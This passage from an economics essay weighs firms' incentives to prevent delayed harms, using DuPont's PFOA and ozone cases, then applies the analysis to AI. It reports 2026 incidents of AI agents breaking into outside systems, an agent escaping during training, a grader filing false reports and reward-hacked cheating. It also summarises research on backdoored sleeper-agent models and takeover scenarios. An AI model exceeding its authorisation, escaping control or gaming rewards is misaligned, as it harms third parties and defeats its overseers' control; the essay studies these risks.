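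Substitutes also gave DuPont a way to profit from a ban. CFCs were cheap, many companies made them, and they made up only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue. The replacements were harder to make and would sell for more, but few customers would pay extra while CFCs remained legal. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont came to support international controls partly for this reason. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that didn't join, which made it harder for foreign rivals to undercut the new products. The controls therefore produced sales within ten years, even though their benefit to public health was fifty years away.

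The scientific evidence also differed. Evidence of PFOA's harm was largely hidden in company files, but anyone with the right instruments could measure ozone. British scientists reported in 1985 that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. In March 1988 an international panel led by NASA reported losses over the northern hemisphere too, and DuPont made its announcement nine days later. Scientists discovered the ozone loss and traced it to CFCs before most of the resulting illness occurred, so governments could act without waiting for people to get sick.

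The discovery of the ozone hole, the threat of regulation and the new work on substitutes all came within about three years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The PFOA case suggests that a cheap technical solution is not enough to make a company act. The incinerator would have cost DuPont at most about 1 percent of the yearly profit the company was protecting, but it would have earned nothing, and no regulator was about to require it.

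## Does uncertainty about future harm reduce spending on prevention?

The DuPont executives who met in 1984 did not know whether PFOA would make anyone ill. In economic theory, this kind of uncertainty can justify more prevention or less, depending on what is uncertain and what people can undo later. The theory therefore does not support, as a general rule, Bengio's argument that uncertainty compounds the effect of delay by making the right amount of prevention hard to work out. The argument is stronger for firms, because they have reasons to neglect uncertain harms that society as a whole does not have.

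### An uncertain discount rate

Economists disagree about the social discount rate, and nobody knows what return investments will earn a century from now. *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman, 1998) showed that discounting at the average of the plausible rates undervalues distant harms.

Suppose the right rate is either 1 percent or 7 percent for all future years, and the two are equally likely. With *continuous discounting*, in which interest builds up at every moment instead of once a year, a dollar due in t years has a present value of e^(−rt). A dollar due in a century is then worth 36.8 cents today if the rate is 1 percent, and less than a tenth of a cent if it is 7 percent. Its expected value today is the average of the two, or 18.4 cents. The single rate that gives the same answer is

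−ln(0.184) / 100 = 1.7%

At the average rate of 4 percent, the dollar would be worth only 1.8 cents.

| Years until the harm | Value of $1 at 1% | Value of $1 at 7% | Average value | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.5 cents | 49.7 cents | 70.1 cents | 3.6% |
| 30 | 74.1 cents | 12.2 cents | 43.2 cents | 2.8% |
| 100 | 36.8 cents | 0.1 cents | 18.4 cents | 1.7% |
| 300 | 5.0 cents | nearly zero | 2.5 cents | 1.2% |

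The effective rate falls because a distant dollar discounted at 7 percent has almost no present value, so almost all of the average comes from the 1 percent case. Weitzman proved that the effective rate approaches the lowest possible rate as the horizon lengthens.

In the chemical example, using the effective rate instead of 4 percent raises the best level of prevention spending from $27.1 million to $30.7 million if the harm is thirty years away, and from zero to $22.2 million if it is a century away.

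The result holds only if high or low rates tend to persist. If a new coin toss each year set the rate at 1 or 7 percent, high and low years would largely cancel out, and the effective rate would stay just below 4 percent at every horizon. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) used two centuries of American interest rates to measure the effect. It compared a model in which rates drift indefinitely with one in which they return to an average, but the historical data were not enough to tell which was right. Weitzman also assumed that the project is small and that its payoff is unrelated to how well the economy does, which would not be true of preventing a global catastrophe.

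Christian Gollier pointed out in *Maximizing the Expected Net Future Value as an Alternative Strategy to Gamma Discounting* (2004) that similar reasoning can give the opposite answer. A dollar invested for a century grows to $2.72 at 1 percent and to $1,097 at 7 percent. The average is about $550, which corresponds to a rate of 6.3 percent. But nearly all of that $550 comes from the 7 percent case, in which high returns have probably made people rich, so an extra dollar matters little to them. Gollier and Weitzman later agreed in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted When Discount Rates Are Uncertain?* (2010) that the rate should decline towards its lowest possible value.

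Some governments have acted on this argument. By 2014, Britain and France had adopted discount rates that fall over time, while the United States still used constant ones (Cropper, Freeman, Groom and colleagues, *Declining Discount Rates*, 2014). A firm that applies one hurdle rate to every future year makes no such adjustment, so uncertainty about the discount rate widens the gap between what it spends on prevention and what society would want it to spend.

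### Should society wait until it knows more?

Suppose scientists think there is a 50 percent chance that a suspected hazard is real. If it is, it will do $400 million of harm unless society prevents it. Prevention costs $100 million now or $150 million in five years, by which time the scientists will know whether the hazard is real. For simplicity, this example ignores discounting.

Suppose that spending $100 million now would avoid $200 million of expected harm, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. If society waits, it has a 50% chance of learning that the hazard is not real and spending nothing, and a 50% chance of learning that it is real and spending $150 million. The expected cost of waiting is therefore $75 million, which is $25 million less than the cost of acting now. This saving is the *option value of waiting*. The ordinary test does not count it because it compares acting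 now only with never acting.

Now suppose that if the hazard is real, there is a 40 percent chance that the harm will become unavoidable before the scientists finish. The expected cost of waiting, in millions of dollars, becomes

0.5 × (0.4 × 400 + 0.6 × 150) = 125

and society should act now. It should wait only if the chance of being too late is below 20 percent.

Two early papers on this problem, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), examined irreversible projects, such as building on wild land. They favoured caution because a society that leaves the land alone can still build on it later. Prevention can be irreversible too, however. If a factory installs expensive filters and the smoke turns out to be harmless, the owner cannot recover the money.

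Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, explained that if the damage is irreversible, society should focus on the possibility that the hazard is worse than expected, because it can relax its rules later but cannot undo the damage. If the spending is irreversible, he explained, the possibility that matters is that the hazard is milder than expected and the money was wasted.

Neither effect justifies waiting if nobody will learn anything in the meantime. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists the chance to gather new information as a separate condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If the scientists in the example will know no more in five years than they do today, waiting only raises the price of prevention from $100 million to $150 million.

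Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, worked out how much evidence of harm a government should require when both the damage and the spending are hard to reverse. In his model, pollution builds up and fades slowly, while the yearly cost of each unit of pollution changes unpredictably. At any time, the government can pay a fixed sum to end emissions permanently. An ordinary cost-benefit test tells it to act once the cost of pollution reaches a certain level. Pindyck found that uncertainty multiplies that level by γ/(γ − 1). If the cost has no upward or downward trend,

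γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

where r is the discount rate and σ measures how much the cost typically changes in a year. If r is 4 percent and σ is 20 percent, γ is 2, so the government should wait until pollution looks twice as costly as the ordinary test requires. If σ is 10 percent, it should wait until pollution looks about 1.4 times as costly.

Waiting is attractive in this model because ending emissions commits society to the whole cost at once, whereas another year of waiting adds only one year's pollution. The conclusion would change if one more year could cause a disaster. Pindyck's survey describes several climate models that left out catastrophes and favoured less prevention at first. Models that included catastrophes favoured early action if pollution made one much more likely. If pollution had no effect on that risk, they favoured more pollution, because a society that might not survive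 anyway has less reason to save for the future. In 2006 Pindyck thought research had not settled which effect was larger for climate change. Summers and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Policymaking for Posterity*, likewise concluded that when people can learn, greater uncertainty about damage may justify either more or less prevention today.

DuPont's case was easier because nearly all of the incinerator's cost was for running it. If PFOA had proved harmless, the company could have shut the incinerator down and saved most of the money. But the PFOA that DuPont released while it waited would not break down, so uncertainty was a poor reason for society to accept a delay.

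A firm may still prefer to wait when society should act, because it counts only the harm it expects to pay for. Suppose the firm in the $400 million example would pay for half of any harm. With the same 40 percent chance of being too late, its expected cost of waiting is

0.5 × (0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 150) = 85

or $85 million. Acting now costs it $100 million, so it waits, although waiting costs society $125 million.

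### Do cautious people buy more prevention?

These calculations assume that people care only about average outcomes. But most people are *risk-averse*, meaning that they prefer a guaranteed sum to a gamble with the same average. Many are also *prudent*, which in economics means that they want to hold more money when they face a risk. *The impact of prudence on optimal prevention* (Eeckhoudt and Gollier, 2005) showed that prudent people may spend less on prevention, although we might expect them to spend more.

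Suppose a woman with $100,000 has a 55 percent chance of losing $50,000 this year. For $5,000 she can reduce that chance to 45 percent. This lowers her expected loss by $5,000, so on average she neither gains nor loses. But if she pays and the loss happens anyway, she is left with $45,000 instead of $50,000. A prudent person dislikes being short of money when things have gone wrong, so she keeps the $5,000 as a reserve.

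The answer changes if the loss comes later. *Optimal prevention and prudence in a two-period model* (Menegatti, 2009) found that prudence raises prevention when people pay for it in one period and face the loss in the next. Suppose the woman cannot save or borrow, and has $77,500 to spend this year and $100,000 next year, when she might lose the $50,000. If she pays $5,000 for prevention, she has $5,000 less this year, which is safe, and on average $5,000 more next year, which is risky. Someone who cared only about averages would be indifferent, but a prudent person buys the prevention. In this respect, delay makes prevention more attractive.

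Both results are clearest when the probability of loss is around one half. When a loss is rare, reducing its probability also makes the outcome less variable, which a risk-averse person likes. Li and Dionne (2010) showed in *The Impact of Prudence on Optimal Prevention Revisited* that even when the cost and the loss fall in the same period, a prudent person may buy more prevention than someone who is indifferent to risk, if their prudence is below a certain level. Peter (2025) wrote in *The Self-Protection Problem* that clear predictions in this field are "notoriously difficult" to derive, even in the simplest model.

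There is some evidence that prudence can reduce prevention in practice, not only in theory. In *Prudence and Prevention*, Mayrhofer and Schmitz combined measures of people's attitudes to risk with records of preventive health care such as flu vaccination. They found that prudence reduced prevention among people over 60. But flu vaccination protects against an illness that may arrive within months, so the finding is weak evidence about harms decades away.

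People may also not know the probabilities themselves, which is called *ambiguity*. *Ambiguity-averse* people give extra weight to the more pessimistic estimates. Whether this increases prevention depends on what is ambiguous. Suppose the chance of harm is either 10 or 50 percent, and a safety measure would halve it. The measure removes 5 percentage points of risk if the chance is 10 percent and 25 if it is 50 percent, so a pessimist values it more. Now suppose everyone knows the chance is 30 percent, but the measure may either work perfectly or do nothing. A pessimist would give more weight to the possibility that it does nothing, and might refuse to pay for it.

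Formal models support this distinction. Berger's *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* (2015) found that ambiguity aversion raises prevention if prevention does not add to the ambiguity and people become less averse to ambiguity as they become better off. But these models work less well for decisions that unfold over time, which is a serious weakness when the harm is thirty years away. *Prevention and precaution*, by Courbage, Rey and Treich, points out that economists disagree about how ambiguity-averse people should revise their beliefs, and that the models can predict plans that people later abandon.

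Prudence probably matters less for large companies than for households. A shareholder with small stakes in hundreds of firms has much less reason to fear one firm's loss than an owner whose savings are all in one factory.

### Harms larger than the firm

The reasons for expecting less prevention are clearer when a firm makes the decision. A judgment-proof firm ignores harm beyond its assets. This matters more under uncertainty, because the same expected harm may come from a small chance of an enormous loss.

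| Harm if it happens | Probability | Expected harm to society | Expected cost to a firm worth $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100% | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $10 billion | 10% | $1 billion | $0.2 billion |
| $100 billion | 1% | $1 billion | $0.02 billion |

The firm can pay in full for a $1 billion loss that is sure to happen. If it instead faces a 10 percent chance of a $10 billion loss, it would pay only $2 billion if the loss occurred, so its expected cost falls from $1 billion to $0.2 billion.

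This also changes how much a firm spends on prevention. Suppose the chemical firm is worth $1 billion and any harm happens immediately. If every accident does $1 billion of harm, the firm spends $39.1 million on prevention, which is the right amount. Now suppose that nine accidents in ten do no harm and the tenth does $10 billion. The average harm from an accident is still $1 billion, so a society that cares only about averages would want the same spending. But the firm can pay at most the $1 billion it is worth, so it expects to pay only $100 million per accident and spends $16.1 million on prevention.

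Limited assets can also make a firm prefer the less predictable danger. The firm worth $2 billion would gain by switching from a process that is certain to do $1 billion of harm to one with a 10 percent chance of doing $10 billion. It would gain just as much if the possible harm were $50 billion, although society's expected loss would then be $5 billion. Managers who would lose their jobs in a bankruptcy may resist the switch, even if it benefits shareholders.

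### Doubt that lasts until the trial

A rich firm may also neglect an uncertain harm if it expects the uncertainty to remain when victims sue. Suppose that, on current evidence, there is a 40 percent chance that a chemical caused the victims' illness, and they claim $1 billion. If scientists will settle the question before the trial, the firm has a 40 percent chance of losing and expects to pay $400 million. If they never settle it, the victims cannot show that the chemical probably made them ill, and the firm pays nothing.

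Lasting doubt reduces the firm's expected damages only when the evidence stays below the standard of proof. If the evidence put the chance at 60 percent, the firm would expect to pay the full $1 billion if scientists were not going to settle the question, but $600 million if they were. Evidence about a new product usually starts below that standard because few people have studied the product, and a disease that takes decades to appear can keep it there for a long time. The firm then has little reason to pay for research that might strengthen the case against it.

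### Why a firm may prefer not to know

Suppose a new product has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case it will do $100 million of harm. A test that would reveal the danger costs $1 million, and a redesign that would remove it costs $5 million. If the firm does nothing, the expected harm is $10 million. If it tests the product and redesigns it only if necessary, the expected cost is

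$1 million + 10% × $5 million = $1.5 million

Testing is also better than redesigning every product without a test, which would cost $5 million.

The firm's incentive to test depends on the liability rule. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) showed that strict liability gives firms the right incentive, because they must pay for harm whether or not they knew of the danger. Under negligence, the incentive depends on how courts treat ignorance. A firm that is liable only for dangers it knew about loses nothing by leaving the product untested, so it does not test. If it is also liable for dangers it should have discovered, ignorance costs it an expected $10 million, so it tests. Courts would find this second standard hard to apply thirty years later, as they would other negligence standards.

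Strict liability encourages testing only if the firm sees a large enough chance of having to pay. If that chance is below 15 percent, the expected cost of an untested product is less than $1.5 million, so testing is no longer worthwhile. Testing can also make payment more likely, because it creates a document that victims' lawyers may later find, as Bilott did with DuPont's files. A firm that expects this has even less reason to test.

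Wendy Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that American law rewards manufacturers for not studying their products. Victims have to prove that a product made them ill, but the manufacturer is often best placed to do the early research. Similarly, under the US chemicals law of 1976, the EPA generally had to find that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk before it could demand tests, so it had little evidence to act on if the company had never looked for a risk.

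Some firms do investigate whether their products are harmful. DuPont studied PFOA for decades, and companies may also test products to protect their customers or avoid an expensive recall. The incentive to stay ignorant is probably strongest when the possible victims are strangers and the illness develops slowly, because the firm is then unlikely to discover the danger through its normal business.

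### How people treat unlikely losses

Firms and households may also misjudge rare losses without any legal reason to. Courbage and colleagues described the empirical research on prevention as limited, and much of the evidence therefore comes from insurance and laboratory experiments.

*Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (1993), by Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey, reports an experiment in which people bid for insurance against unlikely losses. Some bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss, so the average bid described few of the participants. *Insurance Decisions for Low-Probability Losses* (2009), by Susan Laury, Melayne McInnes and Todd Swarthout, found that people were more willing to insure against a rare large loss than a common small one with the same expected loss. We therefore cannot assume that people generally ignore small probabilities.

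How people learn about a risk seems to affect how much weight they give it. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared people who read the probabilities with people who had to learn them by sampling the outcomes. Those who read the probabilities tended to give rare events too much weight, whereas those who sampled gave them too little, partly because a small sample often contains no rare events.

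Flood insurance purchases show a similar effect outside the laboratory. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Justin Gallagher, 2014) found that more Americans bought flood insurance in the year after a flood in their community, but the increase gradually disappeared. Purchases also rose, by about a third as much, in communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had. Seeing a disaster nearby therefore seems to have been enough to change people's behaviour for a while.

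These were mostly households and experimental subjects, whereas a large company can employ specialists to estimate risks. But its managers also learn from experience, which is especially misleading when harm is delayed. If a chemical takes thirty years to cause cancer, a plant that starts using it will see no cases for thirty years, whether its precautions are good or bad.

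## How long are the delays between AI decisions and their harms?

Some AI harms become known much sooner than cancers caused by industrial work. When AI agents run by OpenAI broke into another company in July 2026, the public heard about it within five days. Other harms, such as doctors losing their skills or citizens losing influence over their governments, would take years or decades to build up, so no single figure describes the delay for AI.

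The table sorts the main kinds of harm by delay. "Measured" means someone has observed the delay or an early sign of the harm, and "argued" means the estimate is based on reasoning alone.

| Harm | Likely delay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins by AI agents | Immediate harm, discovered after days or months | Measured |
| Flaws left by training | Days to years | Persistence measured in the laboratory, longer delays argued |
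| Misuse of released models | About a year to indefinite | Early misuse measured, later misuse argued |
| Dependence on chatbots | Weeks for early signs | Measured, but the cause is unclear |
| Loss of skill | Months for early signs, years for the consequences | Early signs measured, consequences argued |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Years to decades | Argued |

### Break-ins that came to light within months

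An *AI agent* is a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In 2026 several developers found that their agents had done things nobody had authorised, mostly during testing or training.

| Incident in 2026 | Act | Developer knew | Public knew | Time from act to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July | 5 days |
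| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 24 September | 98 days |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | From April | By late July | 30 July | Up to 4 months |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | July | 18 September | 110–140 days |
| OpenAI model spends someone else's cryptocurrency | 26 June | September | Mid-October | About 16 weeks |
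| OpenAI agent escapes during a training run | 20 September | By 25 September | 25 September | 5 days |
| OpenAI's automated grader tries to file false reports | 6 October | By 16 October | By 16 October | At most 10 days |

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected the intruders itself. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that same day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI too. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. It therefore took longer to identify the source of the attack than to discover it, even though OpenAI was already investigating a security problem of its own.

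OpenAI may have had earlier warnings. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. One was an alert on 27 June that OpenAI took for part of the test, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). (Infobae's account of the complaint dates the agents' actions against Hugging Face to 9–16 July, a longer period than other sources give.)

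In the Australian case, an agent researching medical spending entered a government portal that held health statistics on 18 June US time, which was 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company didn't email the government until 10 September. Officials saw the email a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Associated Press' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* reported that the prime minister made the incident public on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". The government said that the agent had not accessed any personal information.

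Companies can also choose how long the public waits to learn of an incident. The break-ins by Google's and Anthropic's models came from the same problem at Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular told the developers about the problem in late July. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Google had detected its own incidents in July (The Brussels Times, *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*). It confirmed them only on 18 September, after a newspaper had reported them. Google said that the affected companies had suffered no damage (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026).

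These dates probably understate the typical delay, because the table can include only incidents that someone has found. Agents capable of such break-ins are new, so nobody could yet have observed a delay of five years. OpenAI found the Medicare case by searching billions of past test and training runs. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October the company had listed 19 incidents on a page it created after the Hugging Face attack. Most dated from May or June, but the earliest dated from January and so probably took about half a year to become public. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times and had made only 27 of those cases public.

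The delay may be longer when a stranger uses an AI agent to attack someone, because the victim must identify both the attacker and the model. In September, Spain's data protection authority reported its first breach blamed on an autonomous agent. It cautioned that the information came from the victim's notification and that the use of a particular model did not mean its developer's systems had been compromised (Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026)). In December, an agent targeted the AI company Perplexity and reportedly breached two other companies (The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026)).

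The final step, payment, has hardly begun. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the Hugging Face attack, and is asking a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). The lawsuit could easily last longer than all the earlier steps combined.

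### Flaws left by training

The dates of the break-ins also leave out the time between a developer's mistake in training and the agent's misbehaviour. Forlini quotes an essay in which Yoshua Bengio argued that OpenAI's scoring program had probably rewarded successful cheating in earlier training runs, which made later cheating more likely. If he is right, the decision behind the Hugging Face attack was made before July, but nobody outside the company knows how long before.

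Some training flaws show up within days. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. It began withdrawing the update three days later, as it explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025). Complaints came quickly because millions of people were using the model and the flaw affected ordinary conversations.

A flaw that appears only under rare conditions could stay hidden for much longer. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The experiment shows that a delayed flaw can survive a developer's attempts to correct it, but not how often such flaws arise by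 accident, because the researchers put this one in deliberately.

Developers replace their models every year or two, which limits the time a flaw has to surface. But a new model can inherit traits from an old one. Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that when two models had the same starting point, one could pick up the other's preferences by training on number sequences the other had produced, even though the numbers had no obvious connection with those preferences. Code that a flawed model wrote can also outlast the model. Human programmers introduced a serious weakness into the widely used software Log4j in 2013, and it became public in 2021. A similar mistake by an AI system could stay in use for just as long.

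### Models that nobody can recall

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose *weights* (the numbers the model learned in training) it has published for anyone to download. Stability AI published the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that offenders were using openly released image models to produce child abuse material. The first documented harm therefore came within about a year, but copies of the model will remain available indefinitely.

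A model can also become more dangerous after its release. Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and Bas (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, examined techniques such as giving a finished model better tools or prompts. Most of these techniques improved performance on the relevant tasks as much as training with five times the computing would have. Bengio and colleagues likewise report that progress increasingly comes from work done after a model's initial training. A developer that tests a model at release therefore cannot be sure what people will be able to do with it three years later.

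But old models become obsolete. If an attacker could use a better model released last month, the old one adds little to the danger. How fast this happens largely determines whether discounting matters. Suppose a released model creates $20 million of expected harm a year forever. Discounted at 3 percent, the harm has a present value of $667 million. At 12 percent, it is only $167 million, so a firm that used the higher rate would count a quarter of the social cost even if it expected to pay for all the harm. If the yearly harm instead shrinks by 30 percent each year as better models replace this one, the two present values are $61 million and $48 million, and the firm would count 79 percent of the social cost.

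### Lost skills and dependence

People who rely on AI for a task may become worse at doing it themselves. The best-known evidence from medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began in late 2021 to use AI to highlight suspicious growths. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

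Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, when they worked without it, the figure was 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 percent. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce this fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Besides chance, a heavier workload could explain the result without any loss of skill. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 734 of them with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors were therefore much busier, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. The patients may also have differed in ways the study did not record. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI would be more convincing.

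If the fall is real, most of the harm would come years later. Corley, Jensen, Marks and colleagues (2014), in *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, followed American patients for up to ten years. For each extra percentage point in a doctor's detection rate, a patient's risk of developing cancer after the examination was about 3 percent lower. If that relationship is causal and holds in Poland, a fall of 6 points would raise the risk by about 20 percent. But a hospital that tracks its detection rate could notice the problem within three months, an early warning that the managers of a plant with a slow carcinogen do not get.

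Students can show a similar effect even sooner. *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Those who practised mathematics with a standard chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than pupils without one, but scored 17 percent lower on the exam that followed, when they no longer had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. This experiment had a proper comparison group, but it measured what pupils failed to learn, whereas the Polish study looked for the loss of a skill that doctors already had. Nobody knows whether either effect would last for years.

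Emotional dependence is harder to attribute to AI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. At least eight American states have sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, alleging among other things that it encouraged paranoia and suicide. The alleged harms appeared within four years of the product's launch.

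### A slow loss of human influence

The harms with the longest delays are ones that nobody has observed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI system trying to seize it. Employers and governments currently need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to look after people's interests. If AI does people's work more cheaply, that reason weakens. A company or country that keeps people in charge may then lose to one that does not. These changes could also reinforce each other, for example if companies that no longer need workers lobby a government that no longer needs those workers' taxes.

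In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. In the decisive type, a single event, such as a takeover by a highly capable system, causes the catastrophe. In the accumulative type, smaller harms such as manipulation, insecure computer systems and the loss of trust slowly weaken society, until it collapses after a shock it would once have survived. On this view, a developer could contribute to a catastrophe through many small decisions that each looked harmless at the time.

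Both arguments describe how a slow catastrophe could happen, but neither shows how likely it is or how long it would take. People may also respond before it is too late. They can vote for laws that protect their influence, and some will own the AI systems that replace workers. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that people also gradually lose the power to pass such laws.

A firm would have little reason to prevent a harm of this kind, whether or not it discounted the future heavily. If dozens of developers and millions of users each contributed a little, no court could work out what any of them owed, even if the collapse came tomorrow.

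### What discounting does to each delay

Suppose that a firm will certainly pay for a harm on the day it appears. If the firm discounts at 12 percent and society at 3 percent, the firm's valuation of a harm T years away, as a share of society's, is

(1.03 / 1.12)ᵀ

The table gives this share and the equivalent figure for a firm that discounts at 7 percent. The last column applies the 12 percent rate to the model of care, using the chemical plant's $1 billion harm.

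| Delay | Share of social value counted at 7% | Share counted at 12% | Shortfall in prevention at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 99% | 97% | 1% |
| 1 year | 96% | 92% | 2% |
| 3 years | 89% | 78% | 7% |
| 10 years | 68% | 43% | 23% |
| 30 years | 32% | 8% | 83% |

For the 2026 break-ins, discounting explains almost none of the underspending, because a four-month delay lowers the firm's valuation of the harm by only 3 percent. With a three-year delay, the firm undervalues the harm by 22 percent but cuts only the least effective 7 percent of its prevention spending. With a thirty-year delay, discounting alone removes most of that spending.

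A firm that expects to pay for only half of a harm undervalues it by half, which is as much as discounting would reduce its weight if it were about eight years away. For harms that arrive sooner, a developer's chance of avoiding payment is therefore likely to matter more than discounting.

Discounting could matter sooner if investors demand high returns or courts are slow. Investors in young companies often want 30 percent a year or more, and at 30 percent a firm counts only half the social value of a harm three years away. A firm that discounts at 12 percent counts 92 percent of the social value of a harm one year away if it pays when the harm appears, but only 52 percent if it pays five years later without interest.

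### When might severe harm arrive?

The most severe harms that researchers discuss depend on AI systems more capable than today's, and forecasts of when those systems will arrive vary widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50 percent date at 2060, so expert forecasts can shift by more than a decade in a single year.

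Later writers disagree just as widely. Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues described in *AI 2027* (2025) how developers might lose control of such systems within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that economic and social change would take decades, because organisations adopt new technologies slowly. Bengio and colleagues thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

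The delay between a developer's decision and the harm can be short even if advanced AI arrives late. If a dangerous system appears in 2047, its developer will decide in 2046 or 2047 how to test it, and the harm may follow within months. The delay is long only for prevention that must start well in advance, such as basic research into how to control more capable systems. If a firm that discounts at 12 percent had to pay for that research at the end of 2026, it would count about 17 percent of the social value of preventing a harm in 2047.

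Uncertainty about the date also affects what a firm prepares for. Suppose a severe harm is equally likely to arrive in two years or in thirty. A firm that discounts at 12 percent then counts 61 percent of the harm's social value, compared with 26 percent if the harm were certain to arrive in sixteen years, the average date. But 96 percent of the firm's valuation comes from the early date, compared with 70 percent of society's. The firm would therefore have a strong reason to buy protection that works within two years and almost none to pay for research that would help only if the harm arrived in thirty.

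## What do economic models say about AI harms that appear late?

If a harm is years away, people may learn more about it before it arrives. Economists have used this point to ask how quickly society should adopt AI. Two of their models lead to nearly opposite recommendations because they are based on different assumptions about how people learn.

### Adopting slowly while evidence builds up

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, after which it harms every industry that uses it. The harm grows as the technology becomes more powerful, as the damage from AI-written disinformation might. Some industries will be unable to switch back.

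Nobody knows in advance whether there will be a disaster, but each year without one makes it less likely. An industry should adopt the new technology once

yearly gain > μ × λ × η × loss from being trapped

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly chance that a harmful technology causes its disaster, and η is the chance that the industry cannot switch back. The loss is the present value of being stuck with the harmful technology instead of the old one.

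In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent, λ is 5 percent and η is 50 percent, so their product is 0.5 percent. The discount rate is 4 percent, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent. If the yearly harm in an industry would be three times the value of its output, being trapped would cost it the equivalent of 193 years of its present output. The yearly gain would have to exceed 0.5 percent of that, which is about 96 percent of a year's output.

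The table applies the formula to an economy whose industries would suffer yearly harm of between one and five times their output.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that the technology is harmful | Industries that should use it, at 2.6% growth | Industries that should use it, at 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
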